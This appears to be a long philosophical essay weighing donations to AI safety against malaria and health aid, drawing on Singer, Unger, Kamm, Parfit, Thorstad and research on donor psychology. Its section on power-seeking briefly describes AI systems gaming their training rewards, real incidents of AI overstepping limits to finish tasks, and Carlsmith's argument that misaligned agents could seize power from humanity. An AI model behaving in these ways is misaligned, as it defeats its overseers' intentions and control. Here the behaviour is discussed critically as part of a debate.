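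Some aid is closer to AI safety in this respect. GiveWell paid the organisation Results for Development to help Tanzania's government keep clinics supplied with amoxicillin, an antibiotic that treats pneumonia. The share of clinics with the drug in stock rose from about 50 per cent in 2017 to 90 per cent in 2022. The government had wanted to increase supplies anyway, so GiveWell had to guess what would have happened without the grant. It found that the availability of other medicines, which the grant didn't cover, had risen more slowly. This was decent but not conclusive evidence that the grant had helped, and GiveWell staff said they would support a similar one again.

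A donor to AI safety can check whether a company changed how it tests its models after a research group published its findings, and whether companies that hadn't seen the findings made the same change. She could then learn whether the research influenced anyone, but she still wouldn't know whether the change made a catastrophe less likely. A donor who funds amoxicillin, by contrast, can rely on a well-established link between the drug and surviving pneumonia.

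Weak feedback doesn't by itself lower a gift's expected value. If our best guess is 0.1 percentage points, uncertainty in both directions may leave that guess unchanged. But people tend to fund the projects with the most impressive estimates, and when nobody can check the estimates, the most impressive ones are especially likely to be wrong. A donor has good reason to mark down an estimate from the people asking for her money.

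### Can safety work make things worse?

Safety research could increase the danger it is meant to reduce, whereas malaria nets hardly ever kill anyone. Safety researchers helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model on people's ratings of its answers. It made language models more likely to follow instructions and less likely to produce abuse, but it also helped companies turn them into popular products, which brought more money and competition into AI development. A better understanding of how models work could also help engineers make them more powerful, and safety testing may reassure a company enough to release a system it would otherwise have held back.

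Suppose $1 billion of safety work has a 60 per cent chance of reducing the risk of extinction by 0.1 percentage points and a 40 per cent chance of increasing it by the same amount. The expected reduction is then 0.02 percentage points, and the number of lives the donor can expect to save falls from 1,600 to 320, still eight times what she would save through aid. With chances of 51 and 49 per cent, she can expect to save 32, fewer than through aid, and if those chances are reversed, she can expect to cause 32 deaths.

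These figures are based on the assumption that the possible harm is as large as the possible benefit, which may be too pessimistic. AI companies would have strong commercial reasons to make their models more useful even without safety researchers' help, so the research may have brought the dangerous capabilities forward by only a few months. Some projects also carry less of this risk. For example, paying someone to check whether a company has kept its safety promises is unlikely to make its models much more capable, though it could backfire in another way, such as by persuading a government that no law is needed.

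The possibility of harm also affects the moral comparison, because the passer-by who wades in after the child doesn't risk drowning ten other children. If endangering people is worse than failing to protect them, a donor who thinks a safety project is about as likely to do harm as good has a reason to avoid it besides its low expected value.

Even successful safety work may harm the poor. Coefficient Giving expects that advanced AI, if people manage it safely, could make the world much richer and reduce the need for aid. Safety measures that delay advanced AI would delay those benefits. But an AI catastrophe would kill the children who sleep under bed nets along with everyone else.

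### Who would have paid otherwise?

A donation also does less good if it pays for something that would have happened anyway. In an example from GiveWell's guide, a donor sends $50 to a vitamin A programme that GiveWell was going to fund in full. GiveWell then has $50 more for its next choice, malaria nets, so her donation in effect funds nets instead. GiveWell calls this "funging", because the money is fungible.

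In AI safety, too, if a large funder would otherwise have paid for a research group, a small donor's $1,000 frees $1,000 of the funder's money for its next-best project. Her gift isn't wasted, but she has to judge it by what that project achieves rather than by the work of the group she gave to. Her money may achieve more if she knows of people the large funders have missed, or of groups that need to avoid depending on a single funder.

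Many people in the field also think it needs skilled researchers and managers more than money. If they are right, a gift that pays for another job may only draw someone away from a different safety project, whereas a suitable person who changes career could add skills that money can't easily buy. A gift that trains new researchers would then be more useful than one that pays to hire existing ones.

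Aid has been moving in the same direction. GiveWell expects its grants to exceed $1 billion in 2026, more than double the previous year's total. Yet more than four million young children still die each year in low- and middle-income countries, most of them from causes that people know how to prevent. Saving each additional child may become more expensive, but donors can still save many more.

### A dangerous world has less future to save

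In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad disputes the seemingly obvious idea that reducing a risk matters more when the risk is higher. Many people who claim that preventing extinction has astronomical value, because of all the people who could live in the future, also believe that humanity is in great danger. Thorstad argues that these two views fit badly together.

His simplest model gives each century of human existence the same value, *v*, and the same risk of extinction, *r*. The expected value of the future is then

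*v*(1 − *r*)/*r*.

If the risk is 20 per cent a century, the future is worth four centuries. If the risk is 0.1 per cent, it is worth nearly a thousand. Suppose somebody reduces the risk in this century by a fraction *f* and does nothing about later ones. Humanity's chance of surviving the century goes up by *fr*, and survival is worth *v*/*r*, which is the value of this century together with the expected value of what follows. The gain is therefore

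*fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*.

The risk cancels out, so halving this century's risk from 20 per cent to 10 is worth half a century of human existence, the same as halving it from 2 per cent to 1. When the risk is high, halving it removes more, but humanity is likely to die out within the next few centuries even if it survives this one. A cut of a given number of percentage points is worth less when the risk is higher. Going from 20 per cent to 19 is worth a tenth as much as going from 2 per cent to 1.

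Thorstad also allows later centuries to be better than earlier ones, but this adds less to the value of reducing risk than one might expect. Even if a century's value grows with the square of its distance from now, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth less than five present centuries when the risk is 20 per cent, though almost 50,000 when it is 0.2 per cent.

The best reply is that humanity is going through a "time of perils", a phrase Thorstad takes from the astronomer Carl Sagan. If the risk is high now but will become very low once people learn to manage new technologies, survivors can expect a long future, so getting through the dangerous period is worth a great deal. Thorstad considers this hypothesis poorly supported. AI could make it true if the main danger comes from the first very powerful systems and those systems then help to control other threats. But anyone who relies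 on this has to defend a prediction about the world long after the danger has passed, as well as one about AI.

None of this affects the donor's 1,600 expected lives, because those are all lives of people alive today. Nor does it make future people irrelevant. If the risk is 20 per cent, cutting it by 0.1 percentage points is worth half a per cent of a century of human existence in Thorstad's simplest model. With eight billion people alive throughout the century, that is four billion years of life. Aid that saves 200,000 children for 60 years each provides 12 million. Thorstad accepts that reducing the risk may be valuable, and on these figures it is still far more valuable than aid, though not astronomically so. His argument is a much bigger problem for someone who thinks the cut is tiny and relies on a vast future to make up for it.

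### Would AI systems seek power?

One can lower the estimate more directly by doubting that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe. The researcher Joe Carlsmith set out in detail one leading argument that it is. On this argument, companies will have strong incentives to build capable AI agents and will find it hard to give them the goals people intend. Some of these agents will then seek power, because power is useful for almost any goal, and they may permanently take control from humanity.

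Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it at any cost. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone predicting a catastrophe therefore has to show that many AI systems would pursue power to the point of disempowering everyone. Showing that the systems have the wrong goals isn't enough, because a system that cares slightly too much about green tea has the wrong goals but doesn't endanger humanity.

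Thorstad also examines the usual evidence that training can go badly wrong. One AI agent, rewarded for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, learned to put a bucket over its head. Another learned to collect keys instead of opening chests with them. He points out that these were very simple systems, and that a modern language model understands why a person wouldn't want such behaviour. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He also thinks that several mathematical theorems about power-seeking establish something much weaker than the argument needs.

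The distinction between finding power useful and seizing it matters, and people who consider catastrophe the likely outcome need to explain why an AI would go from one to the other. The conversation with GPT-4o is weaker evidence. A model can describe the right thing to do and still do something else when it is acting by itself on a long task, just as a dishonest accountant can pass an ethics exam. Thorstad also aims to show only that the leading arguments don't establish their conclusion. Showing that the probability is negligible would take a much stronger argument. If the donor divided her estimate of 0.1 percentage points by ten because of his objections, AI safety would still save an expected 160 people for her $200,000, compared with 40 through aid. Aid would save more people in expectation if she divided it by a hundred.

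AI could also cause a catastrophe without seeking power, for instance by helping terrorists make a weapon. The Forecasting Research Institute asked forecasters about smaller disasters, which kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Forecasters most often expected these to come from cyberattacks and from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and the median expert put the chance of at least one by the end of 2050 at 62 per cent. Work on the goals of AI systems might do little to prevent such disasters, so a donor who finds Thorstad convincing could support work on misuse instead.

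Defenders of AI safety can now point to actual incidents in which AI got out of control, which Singer mentioned to the Associated Press in 2026. These weaken the suggestion that only very simple systems go wrong. If a modern system does what its developers tried to prevent, understanding their wishes was evidently not enough to stop it. But overstepping limits to finish a task is very different from having the goal of ruling the world, so the incidents don't supply the step that Thorstad says is missing. They also don't show whether donors' money would have made any difference.

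Governments and companies have also begun to treat some models as dangerous. Anthropic, an AI company, held back its Mythos model, and in June 2026 the American government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of the company's later models. Some of the institute's forecasters took Anthropic's decision as a sign that AI had become dangerously capable. The decision is stronger evidence that people could use a model to do harm than that a model would do harm on its own.

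The forecasters disagreed about whether smaller disasters would lead to protective laws before a larger one could happen. If such laws do come first, governments may end up doing much of what donors now pay for, and a gift today will make less difference than it seems to. If the smaller disasters come too late or governments ignore them, work already done by then will matter much more.

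## Does it matter how far away the victims are, in space or in time?

The child in the pond is a few steps away and will drown within minutes. A donor to a malaria charity helps children thousands of miles away. Someone who gives to AI safety may protect people everywhere, including her neighbours, but perhaps from something that won't happen for decades, when many of those at risk will be people who aren't alive today. Singer argued that distance in space makes no difference to what we owe. The same may not be true of distance in time, because our choices now partly determine who will live later, but not who already lives far away.

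### Two ponds abroad

In 2004, Singer wrote that nobody he knew of had disputed his claim about distance itself. His critics had mostly argued that we owe more to our families, friends, neighbours and fellow citizens. One of them, Raymond Gastil, complained that Singer treated our obligations to everyone as equal. We often live near the people we have such ties to, but not always. A nurse working abroad, for example, has a strong tie to her son at home but none to a stranger in the next street.

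The philosopher Frances Kamm disputes the claim about distance itself. She addressed the question in *Rescue and Harm* (1999), which discusses a book by Peter Unger. Her paper *The new problem of distance in morality* appeared in the same collection as Singer's remark.

Kamm compares two cases that differ only in distance. In the first, you are visiting a foreign country and walk past a pond in which many children are drowning. Only you can see them, and you can save one by putting the $500 in your pocket into a machine that will scoop the child out. In the second, the pond is in a distant part of the same country. Only you know about it, and putting the same $500 into a machine beside you will certainly save one child there. None of the children is a neighbour or a fellow citizen, and you are equally sure of success in both cases. Kamm thinks your duty to help is stronger when the pond is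 nearby.

The University of Southampton's *Charity Obligations* summarises her reason. From any person's own point of view, what is close "looms larger" than what is far away. Morality allows us to act from that point of view, but if we do, we acquire strong duties to people near us. The duty is thus a kind of counterpart to the permission to put one's own life first.

Taken literally, however, this reasoning would exempt those who do the most for others from the special duty to people nearby. A woman who gives away everything above a subsistence income hardly acts from her own point of view, so it isn't clear why she would have a special duty to the child beside her. It is also odd to count a stranger as part of my concerns just because he has wandered into my street. And even if Kamm is right that the duty to the nearby child is stronger, the duty to the distant one may still be strong.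 If you had to give up $3,000 for the nearby child and only $1,000 for the distant one, most people who never give would still be doing wrong.

Kamm also thinks the usual question, whether we owe more to strangers who are physically near us, is too narrow. You might be far from the victim but close to the threat, or to the only means of stopping it. She imagines someone standing at one end of India with arms long enough to reach a drowning child at the other, and it is hard to say whether that child is near or far. An engineer who works beside a dangerous AI system probably has a stronger duty than a donor in another country. This is more likely because she understands the system, can do something about it and helped to build it than because she is near it, since her duty wouldn't weaken if she worked from home.

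### The ruined seat and the unanswered letter

In *Living High and Letting Die*, Unger (1996) argues that our different reactions to nearby and distant need have little to do with what matters morally. In his best-known pair of cases, you are driving a vintage Mercedes when you meet a man with a badly cut leg. He isn't about to die, but he will lose the leg unless you take him to a hospital fifty miles away. His blood would soak the leather seats, which would cost over $5,000 to restore, so you drive off. Another driver picks him up the next day, and he survives but loses the leg. In the second case, you throw away a letter from UNICEF, even though you correctly believe that more than thirty children will die soon unless you send $100.

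Most people think that driving off was very wrong and that throwing away the letter wasn't wrong at all. Unger finds this puzzling because the details of the cases suggest a stronger reason to help the children. Helping the man costs over fifty times as much as the letter asks for, only he suffers, and he loses a leg and not his life. He also brought the injury on himself by trespassing on a field to watch birds and cutting himself on barbed wire, while the children did nothing to cause their situation.

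Unger's letter greatly understates the cost of saving a child. By GiveWell's figures, saving one child with malaria nets costs about $5,500, so a $100 gift has about a one in 55 chance of saving anybody. We can fix this by having the letter ask for $5,500. The two cases then involve about the same sum, with one man's leg at stake in one and one child's life in the other. It is still hard to justify the lenient reaction to ignoring the letter by what the victims stand to lose.

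Unger thinks we judge the two cases differently because the injured man's need is conspicuous and the children's isn't. By this he means that the man's need grabs our attention, not that we see him more clearly. We can clearly see a shabby person lying in a gloomy New York street and hardly notice his need, whereas a well-dressed person in trouble in a pleasant neighbourhood gets our attention at once. Since a need doesn't become more serious when someone notices it, Unger concludes that the judgement about the letter is the one we should give up.

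Unger compares himself to an abolitionist talking to a slaveholder before the American Civil War. The slaveholder can see that punching a stranger is wrong, but sees nothing wrong in owning slaves because so many pleasant people around him do it. The abolitionist asks him to compare what the two acts do to their victims. The analogy is a reply to anyone who defends the unhelpful letter-reader by saying that her conduct doesn't feel wrong. It doesn't show that her conduct is wrong, because slaveholders harmed their slaves and she harms nobody. Unger notes that it would also be logically consistent to excuse both the driver and the letter-reader. He thinks condemning both is far more reasonable, and most people who picture the man by the road will agree at least that the driver acted wrongly.

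Another weakness of Unger's pair of cases is that they differ in several ways at once. The man with the cut leg is near as well as conspicuous, he asks you for help in person, and nobody else is on the road. UNICEF sent its letter to many people, and more children will need help after you reply. Anyone who thinks that one of these differences matters can accept the reactions to both cases and reject Unger's explanation. Unger does examine nine differences, one at a time and in combination, but we can't tell from the original pair which of them produces the reactions.

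### Meeting someone in need

Perhaps closeness matters because it usually means meeting the person in need. The philosopher Fiona Woollard thinks we have an especially strong duty when we personally encounter another person's need. Her view fits the pond case, where the passer-by comes face to face with the child, and it explains why someone who knows only that children die of malaria seems to owe less. Sinclair similarly suggests that leaving the child is especially wrong because the passer-by takes in her plight and walks on.

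Setiya's *Other People* (2023) examines what such a meeting might change. Setiya argues that concern for people as individuals depends on personal acquaintance, just as we can't love someone we know only from a description, such as "the tallest person in Peru". He thinks several recent arguments about whom to save rely on a kind of concern that is rational only towards people we are acquainted with. To explain what acquaintance is and why it matters, he draws on Emmanuel Levinas, a French philosopher who based ethics on the encounter with another person's face.

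A donor who knows only that her money will save "some child in Borno" can't feel that concern for the child, but that doesn't mean she owes the child less. Suppose a technician sees a warning light and knows it means somebody is suffocating in a sealed room in the next building. She can open the door from her desk. She hasn't seen or heard the person and doesn't know who it is, but finishing her coffee first would be as bad as leaving a child to drown in a pond. If the light counts as an encounter with the person's need, UNICEF's letter may count as one too.

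The technician's duty counts against the view that strong duties always require an encounter. It is compatible with Woollard's claim that encounters can strengthen duties, and most people probably would think worse of a technician who ignored the person's shouts than of one who ignored a light. But that may be a judgement about her character rather than her duty, since ignoring a voice takes more callousness.

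### Changing one thing at a time

Pummer tries to avoid the trouble with Unger's pair by using cases that differ in as few ways as possible. Near and Far isolate distance, and Vivid v. Dull isolates how forcefully a stranger's plight strikes you. Vivid Plus Near combines the two, in case they matter together but not separately. He concludes that none of these differences affects what we are required to do. Violetta Igneski reports in her review for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that, on his view, distance never permits anyone to save fewer people, although special connections and sacrifices over a lifetime can.

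Kamm argues that vividness can't explain why the duty to nearby victims is stronger. If a device showed you a distant stranger's suffering, she thinks you could permissibly switch it off. But closing your eyes at the pond wouldn't release you from the duty to save the child. So if your duties to the two victims differ, it must be because one of them is near.

Pummer thinks that a viewer who can save the distant stranger with little sacrifice must do so whether the screen is on or off, and that turning it off only makes it easier to do wrong. Turning it off may seem permissible because we imagine a screen that shows endless suffering, most of which the viewer can't prevent. If it showed a single person whom she alone could save by pressing a button, turning it off would seem as bad as closing her eyes to the child drowning in the pond.

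Poorly controlled comparisons have misled people on both sides. Someone who compares the pond with a charity appeal and finds a large difference may attribute it to distance, when the cases also differ in how many people need help, who else could provide it and whether anyone asks in person. Singer and his defenders can make the opposite mistake, concluding that distance makes no difference because you obviously must save both a nearby stranger and a distant one when neither rescue requires any sacrifice. Such a case can't reveal a difference in strength, because even a much weaker duty would require you to help. In a better test, the rescue requires a large sacrifice or you can save only one of the two strangers.

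Pummer does use conflicts of this kind. He says that you ought to save two distant people through a malaria charity and leave one stranger in a pond. Igneski disagrees with him about that case and expects many readers to disagree too. She also objects that his explanations will persuade mainly those who share his reactions to the examples, and that he overlooks political differences between a pond and a charity. For example, some critics believe that foreign aid weakens a country's institutions, which pulling a child out of the water can't do. That is a good reason to check what a charity achieves, but it would apply equally to a charity in the next town.

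Kamm's two ponds are a fair test, and they support at most a modest moral difference between near and distant victims. A reader who feels that difference may also be picturing the nearby children more clearly, even though the description gives her no reason to. The difference does little to favour aid over AI safety. A donor in Chicago meets neither the child who sleeps under the malaria net she paid for nor most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill. Some of those people live in her building, so if nearness matters, AI safety may even have a slight advantage.

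### A trap in the wood

People can be distant from us in time in different ways. Suppose a catastrophe kills everyone in 2050. Maya is thirty today, and her death is years away. Her daughter doesn't exist yet, but will be born in 2035 and die in the catastrophe. Maya's grandchildren will exist only if there is no catastrophe.

Delay by itself doesn't seem to matter. If a man hides a trap in a wood and it breaks a child's leg a hundred years later, it is no excuse that the child hadn't been born when he set it. Parfit made the same point about someone who leaves broken glass in the undergrowth. Both people cause harm, which we usually judge more severely than failing to prevent it. Suppose instead that a walker finds the trap and somehow knows that it will injure a child in a century unless she spends a minute disarming it. She ought to disarm it, and it is hard to see why her duty would be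 any stronger if the child were due to arrive that afternoon.

Treating later injuries as less bad merely because they are later has strange results. With a discount of 5 per cent a year, one death today would be worse than 130 deaths a hundred years from now. Economists often discount future money at such rates, and they can justify this because money earns interest and people may be richer later, but neither reason makes a later injury less painful.

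A real walker, however, can't know what will happen in a hundred years. Someone else may find the trap first, it may rust, or people may stop using the path. If there is a 2 per cent chance each year that one of these things happens, the chance that the trap is still dangerous after a century is about 13 per cent. At 5 per cent a year, that chance is below 1 per cent. Time therefore affects the duty in the way Singer allowed that distance could, by making us less sure that our help will do any good.

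Delay also gives other people time to act, and they may know more than we do. A donor who expects dangerous AI in 2080 has some reason to leave the technical research to people who will be able to study the systems of 2070. But some precautions become harder to take with time. For example, it may be easier to require safety tests before hospitals, armies and banks depend on a system. Whether it is better to act early therefore depends on the precaution, as it does with ordinary dangers such as floods.

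One might still object that the duty of easy rescue covers only people in danger, and Maya isn't in danger yet. But a doctor who finds a slow-growing tumour that will kill a patient in twenty years, and can safely remove it now, shouldn't send him home because he feels well. Maya's case differs because the AI system that might kill her, unlike the tumour, doesn't exist yet, and whether anyone builds it depends on decisions that companies and governments have yet to make. That makes the danger less certain and gives those decision-makers the main responsibility for avoiding it, but Maya's death would be just as bad if they chose badly.

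### Who would have been harmed?

The case of Maya's daughter raises a stranger problem, because policies can affect who is born. Each of us came from a particular egg and sperm. If Maya had conceived a month later, she would have had a different child, just as siblings are different people. Any policy that changes where people work and whom they meet will also change when they have children, and after a few generations nearly everyone alive will be someone who would not have existed under a different policy.

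Parfit called the resulting difficulty the non-identity problem and discussed it in his 1984 book *Reasons and Persons*. In one of his examples, a country can either conserve its natural resources or use them up. If it uses them up, people live slightly better for a couple of centuries and then much worse for a long time afterwards, though their lives are still worth living. Using up the resources seems wrong, yet none of the people in the poorer centuries would have been better off if the country had conserved them, because those people would never have been born. If an act is wrong only when it is worse for somebody, it is hard to explain why this one is wrong.

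The problem doesn't arise with the trap, since burying a trap in a wood has hardly any effect on who is born, but it does arise with a large effort to make AI safe. Suppose a government passes a strict law in 2030 that slows AI companies down and prevents the catastrophe of 2050. Because of the law, Maya changes jobs, meets a different man and has a son instead of the daughter she would otherwise have had. The law didn't save the daughter, because she never existed, and without the law the son would never have existed.

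Parfit thought our reasons shouldn't depend on whether our choices affect who is born. In his view, if the same number of people will live whatever we choose, it is worse if those who live are worse off than the people who would have lived instead. This seems right for Maya's child. A builder who fits a fire alarm in a new school doesn't need to know which children will attend, or whether the building work will affect who is born in the town. The alarm matters because some children will be there, and they should be protected from fire. Similarly, there will be children in 2050 whatever governments do in 2030, and we can have a duty to protect them, whoever they turn out to be. This duty is still fairly close to the duty to rescue, but it doesn't require that any particular person would be worse off without our help.

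Nothing similar can be said about Maya's grandchildren, because if everyone dies in 2050, nobody will be born in their place. Unlike the child in the pond, they don't already exist and need help. A couple who decide not to have children don't abandon anyone in need either. If we had as strong a reason to create a happy person as to save one, then couples who could raise a child without much sacrifice but chose not to would have to be judged like the man who walks past the pond, and hardly anyone judges them that way.

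Existence may benefit a person, as Beckstead, Singer and Wage argued, but giving someone a benefit is different from rescuing them. The absence of later generations may also be very bad without being bad for anyone, because science, music and everything else people have built up together would end. Someone who believes this has a reason, perhaps an extremely strong one, to prevent extinction. But that reason is different from the reason to wade into the pond, so a reader can consistently reject it while agreeing that we should save the drowning child.

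The non-identity problem matters even more for catastrophes that kill nobody. MacAskill worries that AI could allow a small group to take power permanently. Such a regime would wrong the first people it ruled and leave them worse off. After two centuries, though, its subjects would all owe their existence to a history that included the regime. If their lives were worth living, they couldn't say that an uprising in 2050 would have made them better off. Anyone who wants to prevent the tyranny for their sake needs Parfit's view or something like it, because the analogy with rescue covers only the first generation or two.

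### How soon could it happen?

Whether a donor would mostly be protecting people alive today or people born later depends on when a catastrophe might come. About eight billion people are alive today. On ordinary assumptions about births and deaths, more than six billion of them will still be alive in 2050 and make up around two thirds of the world's population, so they would be most of the victims of a catastrophe around then. By 2100, only a little over a billion of them will be left, all at least 74 years old. They will be perhaps one person in eight, so most victims would be people born later.

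MacAskill thinks AI may match human abilities within a few years, while the Forecasting Research Institute's experts are divided over how fast it will progress. Even after very capable AI arrived, we wouldn't know when a catastrophe would happen, if one happens at all, because people could live safely with such systems for decades before something went wrong.

The institute's forecasts of catastrophe are more useful here than forecasts of capability. The median expert puts the risk of catastrophe five times as high if AI progresses rapidly as if it progresses slowly, but in both scenarios places about half of this century's risk before 2050.

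We can use this to roughly correct the earlier estimates for people now alive. Suppose the risk of extinction has the same timing and is spread evenly within each half of the period. An extinction this century would then kill, on average, about five and a half billion of the people alive today, instead of eight billion. To match aid, AI safety work would need to achieve a risk reduction nearly 50% larger, which is a small change compared with the uncertainty about what that work achieves. The people alive today who were still living at the time of the extinction would also be older, so each would lose fewer years of life than the 40 Bostrom estimates.

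Other estimates cover much longer periods and need a larger correction. Ord's estimate of one in ten covers the next hundred years, and if most of that risk comes near the end, it mainly threatens people who aren't born yet. Cappelen and his colleagues estimated a risk of one in 16 over the next few thousand years. A donor can't multiply that figure by eight billion to work out how many people alive today could be saved, because they will all be dead for nearly all of that time.

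### Existing people and future lives

A donor who thinks an AI catastrophe, if one happens, will come by about 2050 can argue for AI safety much as she would for malaria nets. Most of the people at risk are already alive and would lose decades of life in a catastrophe. Neither their distance nor the delay gives her a reason to ignore them, though she still has to consider how likely her money is to help. She can also count children born before then, as long as she accepts that it doesn't matter which children they turn out to be.

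If she expects the danger in 2150, she can't identify anyone alive today whom her gift would save. She can still say that there will be people then and that we shouldn't leave them a hazard. This is a good reason to act, particularly where a precaution is cheap now and would be expensive later. But the people of 2150 will have had more than a century to protect themselves, and she knows much less about what would help them than about what would help Maya.

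The drowning-child argument doesn't extend to the generations who would be born if a disaster were averted, whatever its date, because allowing people to exist isn't rescuing them. Extinction in either 2050 or 2150 would prevent an enormous number of lives, and on Bostrom's or Beckstead's view this is the main reason to avoid it. Someone who gives for that reason may be giving to the best cause there is, but she needs a separate argument about the value of future lives.

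## Why does a drowning child move people more than a statistical risk?

In 1987, eighteen-month-old Jessica McClure fell down a well in Texas, and strangers sent more than $700,000 to help her. They sent nothing comparable for the thousands of American children who would die in car accidents over the next year. Those children were statistical victims, people who will be harmed unless somebody acts but whom nobody can identify in advance. Most of the people AI safety work might protect are just as anonymous. If their danger doesn't move us only because we can't picture them, our lack of feeling may be a poor guide to what we owe them.

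### Rokia and the three million children

Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) tried to measure this difference in *Sympathy and callousness*. In the first of four experiments, they paid 121 people at a university in Pennsylvania $5 each to complete an unrelated survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. One version had a photograph of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali who faced severe hunger. The other gave figures, such as the more than three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. Among people who read only the letter, those who saw Rokia gave an average of $2.83, and those who saw the figures gave $1.17.

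The other participants first read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to a specific person in trouble than to statistics. They gave $1.36 for Rokia and $1.26 in response to the figures. The lesson made their giving more consistent, but only because they gave less for Rokia. In a later experiment with 159 people, Rokia's story raised $2.38 by itself but only $1.43 when shown with the figures.

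Rokia's letter differed from the other one in several ways, since it had a face, a name and a single child. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had already tried to isolate the effect of identification. In a laboratory game, some players lost their money, and luckier players could give them a share of theirs. They gave more when the recipient had already been chosen by number than when the draw was still to come, though they knew nothing about the person in either case. In a real appeal for Habitat for Humanity, a charity that builds houses, people also gave more when told that the charity had already selected a family than when told that it would select one, though neither letter described the family.

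Later researchers have had trouble finding the effect. In 2016, Lee and Feeley combined 41 comparisons and found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying victims and helping them. Identification therefore explained about 0.25 per cent of the variation in helping, whereas the type of victim had explained about 6 per cent in the first Rokia experiment. Identifying a single victim worked a little better, with a correlation of 0.10, but identifying a group seemed, if anything, to reduce help.

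When Maier and colleagues reanalysed those comparisons to correct for journals' preference for positive results, the correlation fell to 0.002. They also repeated parts of the Rokia study online with about a thousand people. The type of victim explained none of the variation in how much people said they would give, and the upper limit of the margin of error was 0.3 per cent. FORRT's online atlas of replications lists the attempt as a failure in its entry *Sympathy and callousness*.

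Those donations were hypothetical, and people may be more even-handed with imaginary money. But experiments with real donors have also been disappointing. Lake (2026), in *New study screens charitable giving research for findings that actually replicate*, describes a working paper by René Bekkers and colleagues at VU Amsterdam, who checked which findings about giving other researchers have been able to replicate. They found that the advantage of a single named victim had not replicated in field experiments or in a registered report, a study that a journal accepts before anyone knows the results. The working paper has not yet been peer reviewed, but its results match those of the larger and more careful of the earlier studies.

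So putting a named child in a fundraising letter probably makes little difference. That doesn't account for the response to Jessica McClure, whose rescue the news media followed for two days. Nor has anyone tested how people react to a child drowning in a real pond. The experiments compare two written appeals, and reading either one is very different from hearing a child shout for help.

### Numbers, distance and extinction

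People are also bad at caring in proportion to numbers, a tendency psychologists call scope insensitivity. In an American survey from the early 1990s, William Desvousges and colleagues asked how much people would pay to keep migrating birds from drowning in ponds of waste oil. The average answers were $80 to save 2,000 birds, $78 to save 20,000 and $88 to save 200,000.

When people do respond to numbers, they often mistakenly focus on the proportion of lives saved rather than the total. Ziano, Xiao and colleagues (2021) describe an experiment from 1997 in which people preferred saving 4,500 lives out of 11,000 to saving 4,500 out of 250,000. The larger proportion seems like more of an achievement. A single child in a well is the extreme case, because saving her saves everyone in danger.

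Some evidence also suggests that people help less as the number of victims grows. Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The identified victim effect*, found that identifying a sick child made people more distressed and more willing to contribute only when there was one child. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis of 41 studies with 13,259 participants, found that people offered less help to larger groups. But when another team repeated one of Kogut and Ritov's experiments with 1,835 Americans, it made no difference whether the letter described one child or eight, or whether it named them. If people do help less as the number of victims grows, the effect depends on circumstances that nobody has identified.

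A nearby victim is usually also one whom we learn about directly, who belongs to our group and whom we can help more effectively. Pummer uses imaginary cases to separate distance from other factors. Nagel and Waldmann did this in five experiments with members of the public, published in 2013 in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation*, and found that distance by itself didn't affect how strongly people felt obliged to help. The evidence on how much people give is mixed. In one field experiment with refugees living locally, people gave less the farther away the refugees were, but a laboratory experiment over longer distances found no significant effect.

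Attention may matter more than distance. *Cues Attention and Charitable Giving* (2026) reports that people gave more to an international cause after being reminded of needs around the world, and less after being reminded of needs at home. In a field experiment with 105,000 donors, an appeal that mentioned fellow donors was meant to increase giving but reduced it by a third, probably because it made people think of their own communities. Nothing about the distant beneficiaries had changed. These experiments are better evidence than Rokia's letter that irrelevant details affect whom we help.

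Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) surveyed 2,507 people in the United States and Britain, using a question based on one of Parfit's. Participants compared three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Most thought extinction was the worst outcome and that people should prevent it. But in one American sample, fewer than a quarter thought that going from 80 per cent dead to everyone dead was worse than going from no catastrophe to 80 per cent dead.

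The answers changed when the catastrophe made people infertile instead of killing them. Close to half then thought that the last step was worse, and about three quarters did when told that survivors would build a wonderful civilisation. People seem to focus on the deaths and think about future generations only when something reminds them to.

It isn't clear that this is a mistake. Someone who believes extinction is bad because of what it does to the people who die should think the first step is worse, since it kills four times as many people as the second. Participants who changed their answers may have noticed something important they had missed, or the researchers may have drawn their attention to one consideration at the expense of another.

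### What would a bias prove?

Singer has long held that we react less strongly to distant suffering because of our evolutionary history and upbringing, and that this isn't a sign of a weaker duty. Unger's argument about conspicuous need has the same form. Philosophers call this a debunking argument because it explains a belief by causes that have no bearing on whether it is true. By the same reasoning, if we feel less about statistical victims only because we can't see them, the weaker feeling is no evidence that we owe them less.

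The conclusion is modest, because discrediting one reason to think a duty is weak doesn't give us a reason to think it is strong. The psychological evidence for the argument is also weaker than it once was. If identifying a victim hardly affects what people give, the lack of an identified victim can't be the main reason they give so little to statistical victims. The experiments on attention supply a better premise, since it is hard to believe that our duties to people abroad change when a letter mentions other donors.

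What people give is different from what they think they owe. Small and colleagues asked participants how far they felt a moral responsibility to help, and how upset, touched and sympathetic they were. Those who read about Rokia didn't rate these significantly higher than those who read the figures, even though they donated more than twice as much when they hadn't read the lesson. Perhaps Rokia's picture made people more willing to act on a duty that both groups recognised. If so, the debunker has no mistaken moral belief to explain in this experiment.

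A more serious problem for the argument is that vividness, if it distorts our judgement, may make us too demanding about the pond rather than too lenient about failures to help everyone else. A sceptic can then agree that the two judgements should match, and make them match by excusing the man who walks past the child. Small and colleagues' participants did something similar when they learned about the inconsistency, though with donations rather than moral judgements. The researchers cautioned that nobody knows the correct amount to give, and that the only bias they had found was an inconsistency.

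Arguing against Singer, Timmerman accepts that people are more easily moved by a child they see suffering than by suffering in the abstract, and that some mistake this for a moral difference. But he argues that anyone who explains away the judgement that Lisa may stop rescuing children must also give up the judgement that we must rescue the child in the single pond.

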